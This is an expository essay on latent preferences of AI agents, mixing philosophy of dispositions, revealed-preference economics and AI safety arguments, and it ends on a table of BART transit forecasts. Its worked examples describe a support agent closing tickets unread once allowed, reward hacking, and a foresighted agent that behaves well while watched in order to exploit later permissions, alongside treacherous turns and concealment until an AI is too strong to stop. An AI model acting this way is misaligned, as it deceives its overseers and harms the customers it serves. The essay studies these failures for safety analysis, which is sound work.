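# Latent preferences over options an AI system has never been able to act on

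## What options, preferences and dispositions mean here

A latent preference is a disposition to choose one option over another that has never shown in behavior because the choice has never come up. Suppose a clerk has worked for ten years in an office with a safe but has never held the key, and nothing has gone missing. His employer knows how he treats the petty cash and the customers because he dealt with both every day, but she has never seen him choose whether to open the safe. If he had the key, he might leave the safe shut for another thirty years or empty it within a week. She can do little more than extrapolate from how he treats the petty cash. This can be true even if the clerk has never deceived her, since he may never have thought about the safe.

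AI safety researchers face the employer's problem with AI systems that do computer work on someone's behalf. Developers and customers decide which files, accounts and programs such a system can reach, and they have reason to expand its access as it proves useful. A system with a spotless record may never have been able to spend money, copy itself to another machine or change the limits on its own running time. Researchers worry about what it would do if it had those options.

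### Options and dispositions

An *option* is a course of action an agent could take, together with the outcome it leads to. An *option set* is all the options an agent has in a given situation; economists call it a menu. "Could" here requires both the general ability to act and the opportunity to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) separates the two with the example of a trained tennis player. When she is at the service line with a ball and racquet, serving is one of her options. If she is miles from any court without a racquet, she still has the general ability to serve, but serving is no longer in her option set. An *untried option* is one the agent has never been in a position to take.

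Economists and logicians describe an agent by a choice function C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines C(B), for every set B of options drawn from a larger stock, as the options in B that the agent has not ruled out. The function has a value for every such set, including sets the agent never faces, but an observer learns the values only for sets that came up. The clerk's employer has not observed the value of C({open the safe, leave it shut}). If there is a fact about what the clerk would choose from that set, that fact is his latent preference.

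The ordinary notion of a *disposition* suggests that there can be such a fact even if nothing has ever happened to make it true. A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way if certain conditions arise, whether or not they ever do. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks. On the simplest analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) traces to Ryle, Goodman and Quine, a thing is disposed to do M in condition C just when it would do M if C came about.

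A glass in thick packing is a problem for the analysis. The glass would not break if struck, yet most people would still call it fragile, since the packing blocks the blow without changing the glass. Some philosophers answer that the packed glass is disposed only to break when struck without its packing. A similar question arises in AI, where a trained system usually sits inside restrictions that other people have put around it. One can ascribe dispositions to the system alone or to the system together with its restrictions. For untried options, it is more useful to ascribe them to the system alone, because the system remains when the restrictions are removed.

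### How developers build an AI agent, and how it acts

Most current AI agents are built around a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Developers first run the model over an enormous body of text, a stage called *pretraining*. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the words that actually came next would have been more probable. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues point out in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* that a model training on a fixed body of text can only output predictions for the current batch, while the range of things it could do if connected to the world may be growing fast.

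In the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, developers set the model tasks, let it make many attempts, score the attempts, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring conduct becomes more likely. The *reward function* is the rule for scoring attempts. It may be a set of automatic tests on a computer program the model has written, or a second model fitted to people's judgements of which of two answers is better. (The term also covers the scoring of outcomes that an outside observer infers from an agent's behaviour.) Training produces a *policy*, the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation. For a language model, the policy can be written as π(a | s), the probability of action a given situation s, where s is the text the model has in front of it. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high average reward over the training tasks.

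In this process, the reward function scores only attempts the model actually made, so an action that never occurred in training never received a score of its own. The policy network can still take any text, including text that describes a situation unlike anything in its training, and compute probabilities for what comes next. When a new option appears, the weights and the text therefore determine how likely each response is, but those responses may not be orderly enough to count as a preference.

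A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, a short passage in an agreed format that names a tool and supplies the inputs, such as a request to open a certain file. An ordinary program around the model reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model sees next, and the cycle repeats until the task is over. Before running a tool, the program can check whether the agent has *permission*. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes permissions from what it calls affordances, the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system has available. Both are external to the model's weights. For example, a mailbox connected to an agent is an affordance, while being allowed to send messages from it, rather than only draft them for a person to send, is a permission.

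The meaning of "capability" varies in this literature. Sharkey and colleagues use "absolute capabilities" for everything a system could do given any imaginable set of affordances, whereas *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) defines an agent's capabilities as the actions it can carry out with the tools and resources it has. An agent that receives a password gains a capability only in the second sense.

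### Three reasons why an option may be untried

An agent may be unable to act on an option because it lacks access, lacks ability, or has never conceived of the option. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate missing access with a system that is able to browse the web but has not been connected to the internet. An administrator can grant access overnight by changing a setting, without changing the model's weights. This makes access the most pressing of the three cases, since the system may have had both the skill and the idea for a long time.

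Agents can also expand their own access. Sharkey and colleagues therefore add a category of "reachable" capabilities, which covers whatever a system could do after using its current position to obtain further affordances. Their harmless example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse to a calculator. Similarly, an agent allowed to read a shared folder could find a password in it, which would expand its option set without anyone having decided to do so.

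An AI system can have access to an option without the ability to carry it out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites an account on which a machine-learning system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". An agent with a command line and a network connection may still be unable to get past the defences of a well-kept server. Its record of never having broken in then reflects a lack of skill, which usually only more training or a newer model can remove. But a change of settings can sometimes supply an ability too. Sharkey and colleagues describe a model with no skill in cyberattacks whose operators put the documentation for attack software into its system prompt, the standing text that precedes every user's request. The model may learn from that text how to use the software, in which case the new prompt has given it a skill that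 would otherwise have required training.

Whether an agent has an option that nobody has thought of depends on what "option" means. Suppose an agent tidies files on a company's servers. It has permission to edit the file that sets how long it may run each day, and it edits hundreds of similar files every week, but lengthening its own running time has never come up in its processing as a possible action. *Practical Imagination and its Limits* distinguishes two senses of "option". In the first, an option is any course of action physically open to the agent, so the edit qualifies. In the second, an option is something the agent deliberates about or could deliberate about, so whether the edit qualifies depends on how much "could" allows.

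Decision theorists call this condition unawareness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) distinguishes people who suspect there are possibilities they have not thought of from people who have no such suspicion. Only the first group can allow for those possibilities, by being cautious or by looking further. No setting controls whether an agent is unaware of an option, but a single sentence in a document it reads can make it aware, as can having room to reason for longer than before. It is disputed whether a system has any disposition towards an option it has never represented.

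The three lacks can occur together. A clerk may have no key, not know how the lock works, and not suspect that there is a safe behind the painting. Giving him the key then changes very little, and his good conduct over the following week is weak evidence about what he would do if he also knew about the safe and how to open it.

### Preference without feeling

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy roughly defines preferring one option to another as taking it to be more desirable or more worthy of choice. Theorists disagree about what this involves, even in humans. Behaviourists, including many economists, treat preferences as a summary of choices. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind that help explain choices, and that machines have none, though they may behave as if they did. Functionalists identify a preference by its role in producing behaviour, and will attribute one to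 a person, animal or machine whenever the best theory of its behaviour requires one.

A preference can be understood as a summary of the choices an agent would make as well as those it has made. On the strictest behaviourist reading, it summarises only the choices actually made, so the clerk has no preference about the safe and "latent preference" is a contradiction in terms. Mentalists reasonably reply that people plainly have preferences among things they cannot choose between, such as which prize to win in a lottery. Counting the choices an agent would make allows for such preferences without requiring mentalism.

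For an AI system, a preference is a stable pattern in what it chooses or would choose, and the term does not imply feeling or consciousness. Stability matters because language models' outputs are partly random. If an agent that buys office supplies takes the cheaper of two otherwise equal offers in 95 runs out of 100, whichever offer comes first and however the request is worded, it has a preference for the cheaper offer. If its choice flips when the two offers change places, it has at most a preference about position. A preference in this sense is a feature of the policy and may differ from the reward function that developers used in training.

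A related term, *propensity*, means how likely a system is to take a given kind of action when it has the means. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate how this differs from ability with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, which usually refused requests for harmful content but produced it when users tricked it with specially built prompts. The model was able to produce such content all along but had a low propensity to do so in response to ordinary requests.

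### Latent, hidden and new preferences

Suppose the clerk gets the key and takes the money. His preference for taking it was *hidden* if he had known for years that he wanted the money and concealed this. It was *latent* if he had never considered taking it but would have done so if given the key at any time in those ten years. It was *new* if he would originally have left the money alone, but holding the key, and the standing that came with it, changed him.

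An AI system conceals a preference when some part of its processing represents the preferred course and also shapes its outputs so that observers do not notice. In a treacherous turn, a system deliberately behaves well while it is weak because it plans to act otherwise once it can. This requires a concealed preference, whereas a latent preference can exist without a plan or a model of the observer.

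It is harder to tell a latent disposition from a new one. In an example from philosophy, a dead wire is connected to a device that makes it live the instant a conductor touches it. The wire conducts whenever anyone tests it, but it had no disposition to conduct until the test gave it one. For an AI agent, the first question is whether the weights changed. Developers who add a tool may also train the model to use it, and that training may explain the behavior that appears afterwards. If they changed only a permission, the case for a latent disposition is much stronger. Even then, the wording of the change matters. A notice that the agent may now make payments adds an option, but if it also says the agent must put profit above everything, it adds a motive too, and what the agent does next is then poor evidence of what it was disposed to do before.

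There may also be no answer to fill the blank in the employer's notes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences distinguishes gaps in a ranking that observation or reflection could fill in exactly one way from gaps that several answers would fill equally well. Some psychologists go further and hold that people construct many of their preferences when asked about them, and that how the question is asked influences the answer. The clerk may have no settled preference about the safe, so that the choice would depend on the clerk's mood that morning. If AI systems also lack settled preferences about some of their untried options, examining them beforehand could reveal at most the odds of each choice.

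## The argument from untried options, and why it needs no deception

The case against relying on a clean record has four premises:

1. An agent's choices bear only on the options that were on offer.
2. The options that matter most for safety have mostly not been on offer.
3. The agent has a tendency about those options, or will have one once they open.
4. That tendency may differ from what the agent's record suggests.

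If all four hold, a good record is limited evidence about what the agent would do with more options. None of the four requires lying or planning. The clerk who has never thought about the safe can satisfy them all, and so can an AI agent that answers every question about itself truthfully.

### What evidence each premise needs

The first premise is that an agent that picks A when it could have had B has shown how it ranks A against B, but not how it ranks C. This is hard to dispute. Choices can still tell an observer something about options outside the set if she makes a further assumption. The clerk's employer can extrapolate from the petty cash to the safe if she assumes, for instance, that he treats all of the firm's money alike. Economists who study revealed preference have worked out which assumptions of this sort an observer needs. For AI systems, someone has to argue that a suitable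 assumption holds.

Developers can settle the second premise by checking a list of the permissions, passwords and tools an agent had, together with the logs of any tests in which they offered it more. The answer may change from one month to the next. With small options, such as spending fifty dollars, developers can make the premise false by offering the option and watching. They cannot do this with the worst options, because if they give a system a real chance to take control away from people and it accepts, they don't get a second attempt. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He expects safe tests to become scarcer as systems improve, because a system that is good enough at hacking, for example, is dangerous to run at all behind ordinary computer security.

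The argument needs only a weak form of the third premise, which is close to certain for a language model because its weights already determine how likely it is to respond in any given way to a new permission. An agent might misuse a new payment permission in one job out of a thousand, with no pattern to the cases. That would hardly count as a preference, but a company that runs a million such jobs should expect about a thousand misuses. A stronger claim, such as that the agent already favours having the money, requires evidence that the choice is stable.

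Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, and the ambiguity of "may" obscures much of it. If "may" means only that a difference is conceivable, the premise is true of everyone and everything, so it gives no particular reason to worry about AI. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance. He also imagines an AI system that never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins during training. Nobody would expect it to start worshipping the spaghetti monster when it first meets one.

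He then considers a harder case. Throughout training, the system has a button that would give it more computing power, which would help with almost any task, and its developers train it to leave the button alone. They want to know whether it will still do so with Dolphins fans. They could leave fans of several other teams out of training, then test the system with them. If it still left the button alone, the developers could be fairly sure that it would do the same with Dolphins fans. So novelty alone doesn't make a record worthless. The fourth premise needs a reason to expect that a particular new option will bring out different conduct, and preferably an estimate of how often. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* offers a general reason, which is that training on outward behaviour leaves many degrees of freedom in the goals a system ends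 up with. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI risk at length, describes a more specific mechanism.

### The AI that makes people smile

Yudkowsky gives his account in *Context disaster*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital. Someone who draws balls at random from a barrel can put statistical limits on what the next ball from it will be like, but has no such guarantee about a second barrel. In this analogy, a weak or confined AI system corresponds to the first barrel, and the same system with more intelligence or freedom corresponds to the second. Yudkowsky recognizes that this proves little by itself. Nobody can guarantee that electrons will have the same mass after January 1, 2017 as before, yet everyone rightly expects that they will. He therefore has to give a substantive reason to think the two barrels differ.

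A *context disaster* happens when a system does good while it is weak or confined and does harm afterwards, using the same decision process throughout. Yudkowsky sorts the foreseeable causes into three classes. In the first, "more options, more problems", the system applies the goal it always had to a wider set of options and finds a new best one that people would hate. The second is the treacherous turn, in which the early good behaviour was deliberate. In the third, "revving into the red", more computation makes some part of the system behave strangely, for example because it starts to take seriously exotic theories of the universe that it never had time to consider before.

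In his illustration, which he admits is extremely oversimplified, programmers train an AI to produce smiles. At first it can make people smile only by doing its assigned tasks well. Later it controls some simple robots and finds out that tickling works. The programmers patch its goal to exclude tickling. It becomes smarter, reads Wikipedia, and discovers heroin. In the end it converts every galaxy it can reach into tiny molecular computers that meet its definition of happiness using as few resources as possible.

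Yudkowsky gives two explanations for why the best option would get worse as the set grows. The first is that training shapes a goal to fit the options the system had at the time. Patches have the same limitation, because they may block one expression of a tendency without removing the tendency. The second explanation, which he calls Goodhart's Curse, is statistical. Suppose an option's score equals its true worth plus some error. The highest-scoring option tends to have a large error in its favour, and a longer list of options contains larger errors. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the largest of three would average a little under one standard deviation, and the largest of a million nearly five.

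One objection is that a system smart enough to do all this would know that the programmers didn't have heroin in mind. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the standard answer that the system would know this, but its goal is smiles, not whatever the programmers meant. This is a good answer for a system whose goal really is that crude, but it doesn't show that training produces such goals. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith points out that language models learn human concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early, from text, which makes these concepts more likely to shape what the models aim at. Yudkowsky writes that people who expect alignment to be hard would rate their surprise at a context disaster at about 1 out of 10, but he is only describing their view and has no data to support it.

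### The inequalities

Yudkowsky also states the first two classes in symbols, which shows exactly where they differ. He assumes that human values and the AI's aims are both consistent enough to write down as numbers.

V measures how good an outcome is by human values. It is zero if the AI is never run, so a positive V means that people are better off for having run it. U is the quantity the AI's choices maximise. Π₁ is the set of policies the AI can understand and come up with at an earlier time t, and Π₂ is the wider set it has at a later time u. Pₜ and Pᵤ are the probabilities the AI assigns to outcomes at t and u, and Qₜ is the probabilities its programmers assign at t.

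Now let π₁ be the policy in Π₁ that the AI expects, at t, to produce the most U. Let π₂ be the policy in Π₂ that it expects, at u, to produce the most U. In both cases the choice is limited to policies it has worked out how to carry out. Finally, E(V | π₁; Qₜ) is the average V to expect if the AI follows π₁, with each outcome weighted by the probability the programmers give it. "More options, more problems" is then the case in which three things hold:

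- E(V | π₁; Qₜ) > 0. The programmers expect the early policy to turn out well for people.
- E(V | π₁; Pₜ) > 0. The AI expects the same.
- E(V | π₂; Pᵤ) < 0. Later, with the wider set, the AI expects its new best policy to turn out badly for people.

A treacherous turn has the same first and third lines, but the second becomes E(V | π₁; Pₜ) < 0. At t, the AI already knows that its current course will end badly by human standards, while its programmers still expect it to end well.

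U is the same function in every line, so the AI's goal doesn't change between t and u. The third line also uses the AI's own probabilities. By then the AI knows that people would hate the outcome, and it goes ahead because it chooses by U.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent handles customer-support tickets and always picks the policy that closes the most per month. At first the software lets it close a ticket only when the customer has accepted an answer. Then an administrator gives it permission to close tickets in bulk.

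| Policy | Tickets closed (U) | Worth to people (V) | Narrow set | Wide set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the tickets | 40 | +40 | yes | yes |
| Solve only the easy ones | 30 | +20 | yes | yes |
| Close every ticket unread | 100 | −50 | no | yes |

On the narrow set, the agent solves the tickets because 40 is more than 30. The company expects +40 a month and gets it, and the agent would forecast the same if anyone asked. On the wide set, the agent closes every ticket unread because 100 is more than 40. V drops from +40 to −50, which leaves the customers worse off than if the company had never run the agent. The agent's behavior changes even though its goal stays the same and nobody lies.

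The company could not have learned from the good months whether it had this agent or one that picks whatever is worth most to people, because the second agent would also solve the tickets on the narrow set. The record is equally likely to have come from either agent, so even ten years of it would not change the odds between them, though it does rule out an agent that prefers easy tickets. Yudkowsky makes the same point about likelihoods with a con man. If you suspect that your partner in tomorrow's billion-dollar deal is a crook, you learn nothing by watching him hand over five-dollar bills today, since a crook would do that too. The ticket agent's record is just as uninformative, although the agent, unlike the con man, has honestly been doing its best to close tickets.

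Only a permission changes in this example, whereas the smile-making AI also becomes much smarter. Carlsmith recommends treating these two kinds of change separately. Predicting whether a kind and honest person would rob you if he could is different from predicting whether he would do so after taking a drug that transforms his intelligence. Carlsmith thinks gains in capability are likely to change a system's psychology more deeply and less predictably than new options do, and that developers should therefore avoid introducing both at once.

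The example has a formal counterpart in reinforcement learning. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions "hackable" relative to a set of policies if the functions rank some two policies in the set in opposite orders. On the narrow set, U and V both rank solving the tickets above solving the easy ones, so they are unhackable. Adding the third policy makes them hackable, because U ranks it first and V ranks it last. The same score can therefore be safe to optimise over one set of policies and unsafe over another. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including those that choose partly at random, any two reward functions are hackable unless they put all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. For any finite set of policies, however, at least one pair outside these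 two exceptions is unhackable.

A set of policies can be hackable under this definition without any harm following. Suppose the ticket agent can also stand idle, which closes no tickets and is worth 0. An agent that solves tickets 70% of the time and idles for the rest scores U 28 and V +28. Solving only the easy ones scores U 30 and V +20. U ranks the second policy higher and V ranks the first higher, so even the narrow set is now hackable, but the agent's best choice is still to solve the tickets, at +40. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises the definition as clearly too restrictive and asks for one with a threshold of true reward, below which hacking has occurred. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also calls the definition strict but keeps it, and applies it to a set of just two policies. Yudkowsky's inequalities already contain a threshold,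 V = 0, and concern only the policy the agent would pick, which makes them the more useful test for untried options.

### An agent that judges actions

The ticket agent cares only about one number, but real systems may be different. Carlsmith argues that safety will depend largely on motivations that apply to actions rather than to long-term outcomes. An agent with such motivations can reject an action because it doesn't follow instructions. Suppose the company has instructed the agent to read every ticket before closing it, and the agent is strongly motivated to comply. When bulk closing becomes available, the agent rejects it and goes on solving tickets at +40, even though it still prefers more closed tickets to fewer. This works even if the agent's values don't exactly match the customers' values.

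Carlsmith is replying to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI with many strange preferences will have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, and so will always want more resources. He answers that one such preference gives the AI a reason to seize power, but other motivations may outweigh it, especially if the routes to power are few and risky.

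The reply weakens the fourth premise, though it leaves a gap that Carlsmith acknowledges. An agent that both follows a rule and pursues an outcome will tend to look for the nearest option the rule doesn't forbid. The ticket agent might open each ticket for a tenth of a second, count that as reading, and close 95 a month. Whether it does depends on how it applies its rule to a case that has never arisen, and its record contains no evidence about that.

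Carlsmith also complains, with some justification, that people worried about AI treat every bad surprise as evidence and ignore the good ones. Today's systems often behave acceptably in situations at least somewhat unlike their training, which should lower our estimate of how often new options lead to new behaviour. It is less clear how much this should lower the estimate for options involving serious power. Carlsmith expects Yudkowsky and Soares to reply that the kind of generalisation that matters most is importantly different.

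### Treacherous turns, Lance Armstrong and King Lear

Bostrom introduced the term "treacherous turn", and he uses it more broadly than Yudkowsky does. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), includes the strategic kind but also describes an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time it can do this only by giving helpful answers and making money. Then it becomes intelligent enough to think of putting electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. If it is already too strong for anyone to stop, it goes ahead, having hidden nothing. If not, it may conceal the idea until it is. Bostrom calls both cases treacherous turns.

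*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, lists two separate motives a weak agent may have for cooperating. Trade may be the best way it has to get what it wants, or it may be trying to look friendly so that its operators won't shut it down. An agent with the first motive need not deceive anyone, but it would still stop trading once it could simply take what it wants.

The narrower use of the term is better, because the remedies differ. A perfect lie detector would expose an agent that is biding its time, but it would find nothing in the ticket agent during its good months, because that agent is not yet deceiving anyone. Carlsmith accordingly treats preventing faked good behaviour as one step and preventing every other failure on new options as a second. He expects the second step to be easier if the first succeeds, because the system is then not trying to hide its weak points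 from the people studying it, but he remains quite concerned about the second step.

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes, draws a similar distinction between two problems. The *Lance Armstrong problem* is that a system that seems well behaved may only be good at hiding what it does. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean before his sophisticated doping operation came to light. He was already using the forbidden option, so better testing could in principle have caught him. The *King Lear problem* is that it is hard to predict how people will treat you when they have power over you from how they behave when they don't. Shakespeare's king gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him, and they show their contempt as soon as he has stepped down.

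King Lear seems the closer match for untried options, since the daughters had never held the kingdom, but it still involves deception, because they flattered their father to get it. Karnofsky's account likewise includes an AI that calculates that its best course is to pass every test people can devise and act differently once it can permanently disempower them. His short statement of the problem is broader. There, the AI really is well behaved while humans are in control, and the question is whether it will still behave well when they are not. In a play about purely latent preferences, the two daughters would mean all their praise and would never have considered what they would do with a kingdom.

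The Volkswagen emissions scandal, Karnofsky's other example of the King Lear problem, is a weaker example of untried options. The company programmed its engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. The engines could do the same things in both places, and anyone could measure their emissions on the road, which is probably how regulators found out. Nobody can safely test an AI the same way, because that would mean giving it a chance to disempower people.

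### When the agent sees the option coming

Latent and strategic cases become hard to tell apart once a system can predict its own future options. Suppose the ticket agent will get bulk closing at the start of its second month if the first month goes well. An agent that doesn't foresee this expects to solve tickets in both months, for a total V of +80. An agent that does foresee it expects +40 followed by −50, a total of −10. Both solve tickets throughout the first month, and the company expects +80 from both. Yudkowsky's Arbital page gives refined inequalities for this pattern, in which the AI expects V to be positive up to time u and negative in the long run.

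Under those inequalities, the second agent is already making a treacherous turn. It has the same goal as the first agent and has behaved the same way so far, but it has made a better forecast. If somebody asked it what it would do with bulk closing, it might answer truthfully. The inequalities describe what an agent expects, but deception also requires that the expectation change what the agent lets people see.

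A small temptation can cause that. Suppose that in the first month the agent could also close a few awkward tickets unread, for U 45 and V −5, and that the company would notice and withhold the new permission. The agent without foresight takes the shortcut, because 45 is more than 40, and is caught. The agent with foresight compares 45 + 45 = 90 for taking the shortcut with 40 + 100 = 140 for declining it, and declines. It now behaves well because of what it plans to do later, which makes it a schemer in the full sense. Yudkowsky's smile-making AI goes through the same change. When it learned to tickle people, it tickled them, and the programmers saw that something was wrong and altered its goal. When it later discovered heroin, it remembered what they had done, so it gave none to anyone and tried to be as reassuring as possible.

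So how much the company learns from an agent leaving the shortcut alone depends on the agent's foresight. If the agent cannot see beyond the current month, its restraint is good evidence that it is not just maximising closed tickets. But if it knows that a better option is coming and that people are watching, its restraint tells the company almost nothing, because a ticket-maximiser would also leave the shortcut alone.

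## What choices from a limited set of options can reveal

The first premise is that an agent's choices reveal its preferences only among the options on offer. Economists have studied what choices reveal since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on what people buy, because nobody could measure the satisfaction they got from it. On his principle, a shopper who takes tea when she could have had coffee *reveals* that she prefers tea, but if she takes tea because the shop has run out of coffee, her choice reveals nothing about how she ranks the two.

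### From purchases to a ranking

Samuelson's principle produces a ranking only if later choices don't reverse earlier ones. His *weak axiom* therefore rules out direct reversals, so a shopper who picks tea when coffee is available never picks coffee when tea is available. Her choices could still form a cycle, with tea chosen over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. Hendrik Houthakker's *strong axiom* of 1950 rules out cycles of any length.

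Both men had in mind consumers who spend a budget on bundles, each containing some quantity of every good. Buying bundle x reveals a preference for x over y if y cost no more than x at the time, and a strict preference if y cost less (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). The *generalised axiom*, or GARP, allows ties, so it forbids a cycle of revealed preferences only if at least one of them is strict. A utility function gives each bundle a number, with higher numbers for better bundles. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when every purchase on it maximises the same utility function within the consumer's budget, where the function must rise when a bundle contains more of any good.

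Even the ranking of options that a person has tried depends on an assumption about her, such as that she prefers more to less. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles could have bought anything, so without some such assumption every list of purchases would fit every theory of maximisation.

Real choosers also make mistakes, so economists use an index that runs up to 1 to measure how consistent choices are. They count a purchase as revealing a preference only over bundles that cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e at which no circular preferences remain. An AI agent whose outputs vary by chance might score 0.95. But a score of 1 would show only that the agent chose consistently among the options it had.

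Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility function fits the purchases, but *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that many may fit. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) states a consequence that supports the first premise. If the purchases do not reveal that bundle A is at least as good as bundle B, either directly or through a chain of other bundles, then some preference fits every purchase and ranks B strictly above A. The observer then cannot establish that A is at least as good as B without seeing more choices or assuming more about the chooser. Researchers who infer reward functions from behaviour face a related problem.

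### Arrow, Sen and the missing option sets

Kenneth Arrow in 1959 and Amartya Sen in 1971 studied choice in general, without prices or quantities. This approach considers an agent's choices from all finite sets of options, whereas consumer theory considers only the sets that budgets create (Bossert and Suzumura 2007). On that assumption, the weak axiom is enough by itself, because an agent satisfies it exactly when one complete ranking without cycles explains all its choices.

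Sen showed that choices from sets of two and three options are enough to test whether an agent's preferences are consistent. The sets of three are necessary because an agent observed only on pairs could prefer a to b, b to c and c to a without violating the weak axiom, since each pair comes up only once. If the agent is then offered all three and picks a, it has chosen a when c was available, although it chose c over a before. Picking b or c would conflict with an earlier choice in the same way, so any choice from the three violates the weak axiom.

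Twenty options form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, and few agents ever face them all. The missing sets are not a random sample, because they include every set that contains an untried option. An observer would need those sets to learn how the agent ranks that option.

An agent's choices among a few options can leave many possible rankings of a larger set. Suppose its choices show that it prefers a to b and b to c, and that it has no ties. A new option d could rank above a, between a and b, between b and c, or below c, so there are four possible rankings. With two new options there are 5!/3! = 20, because five options can be ordered in 120 ways and one in six of those keeps a, b and c in the right order. With ten new options there are 13!/3!, or about a billion. Observing more choices among a, b and c would not rule out any of these rankings.

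The count isn't a probability. An observer may have good reason to think the agent ranks d last, for instance because the agent comes from a population that nearly always does. But the agent's choices among a, b and c can't provide that reason.

### When structure helps, and when it stops helping

In consumer theory, options have more structure than a, b and c. Suppose a consumer has an income of 10, two goods cost 1 each, and she buys 5 units of each. Later the price of good 1 rises to 2 and her income rises to 15. She can now afford up to 7.5 units of good 1, but she can buy at most 5 if she is to be consistent with her first choice.

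To see why, suppose she bought 6. They would cost 12, leaving 3 for good 2, so her bundle would be (6, 3). That bundle cost 9 at the old prices, and she had 10 to spend, so her first purchase revealed a strict preference for (5, 5) over (6, 3). But (5, 5) costs exactly 15 at the new prices, so she could have bought it again, and buying (6, 3) instead would reveal the opposite preference. The same holds for any quantity above 5. If she buys x units of good 1, she can afford at most 15 − 2x of good 2, so the bundle would have cost at most 15 − x at the old prices, which is less than 10 whenever x is more than 5.

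Her first purchase doesn't show how much of good 1 she would now buy within the limit. Three consumers who would all have been content with (5, 5) at the start could now buy different amounts. One who only wants the two goods in equal amounts would buy 5 units of good 1. One whose utility is √(x₁x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities, splits her spending equally and would buy 3.75. One who regards the goods as interchangeable would buy none, since good 2 is now cheaper.

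The limit rules out only bundles she has already passed over. The option set is new, but every bundle in it with more than 5 units of good 1 was also affordable the first time. The assumption that more is better also lets an observer rank bundles she could never afford. For example, (6, 6) would have cost 12, which was beyond her means, but it ranks above (5, 5) because it contains more of both goods.

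Neither argument applies to a third good that has never been on sale. Suppose it goes on sale at a price of 1, with the original prices and income restored. Two consumers both have the utility √(x₁x₂) + v·x₃, where x₃ is the quantity of the new good and v is the utility each unit of it adds. Before it went on sale, they both bought (5, 5), whatever their v. Now a consumer with v = 0.1 buys none of it, and one with v = 2 spends her whole income on it. The earlier purchases place no limit on how much of the third good a consumer buys beyond the limit set by her budget.

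An experimenter who chooses the questions can learn much more about a person's preferences than someone who watches them shop. *Recovering utility* (2023) proves that some growing series of finite choice experiments identifies a person's preference in the limit, provided that the preference is continuous and never treats a better prize as worse. The result covers gambles whose prizes all lie between a fixed minimum and maximum, and it assumes that the person has such a preference. Both conditions are demanding for an AI system, because developers cannot put the most dangerous options into an experiment and the system may have no settled preference about some of the others.

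### Forecasting demand for a railway before it opened

Companies and governments often need to predict demand for things nobody has been able to buy. In 1966 the economist Kelvin Lancaster suggested that treating goods as collections of characteristics could make this possible. If people want a car for its speed, comfort and running costs, then a new model may only be a new mixture of things they have already paid for. Daniel McFadden, another economist, developed a statistical method on similar lines and found a hard test for it in the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway then under construction around San Francisco.

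A logit model gives each way of getting to work a score V, the weighted sum of its attributes, such as cost and walking time. The probability that a commuter chooses option i is e^(Vᵢ) divided by the sum of e^V over all the options she has. Analysts estimate the weights from past choices. Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*, reports a version fitted to 771 workers before the BART rail system opened, of whom 429 drove alone, 178 shared a car and 164 took a bus. The weight on walking was −0.0689 a minute and the weight on riding in a bus was −0.0259, so a minute of walking deterred people about as much as 2.7 minutes of riding. Ten more minutes of walking per day, other things equal, halved the odds of taking the bus rather than driving.

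To add BART, Train needed its fares and travel times, which he could calculate, and a value for everything the model did not measure, such as comfort or the fear of crime. The model represents those things with a constant for each way of travelling, and nobody could estimate a constant for a railway without passengers. He therefore assumed that walking to BART was like walking to a bus, and driving to BART like driving to a bus. He then compared the forecast with what a new sample of commuters did after the trains were running:

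| Way of getting to work | Forecast share (%) | Actual share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.19 | 59.53 |
| Sharing a car | 20.95 | 21.57 |
| Bus | 13.57 | 12.13 |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.53 | 0.63 |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| BART, reached by car | 3.94 | 5.20 |

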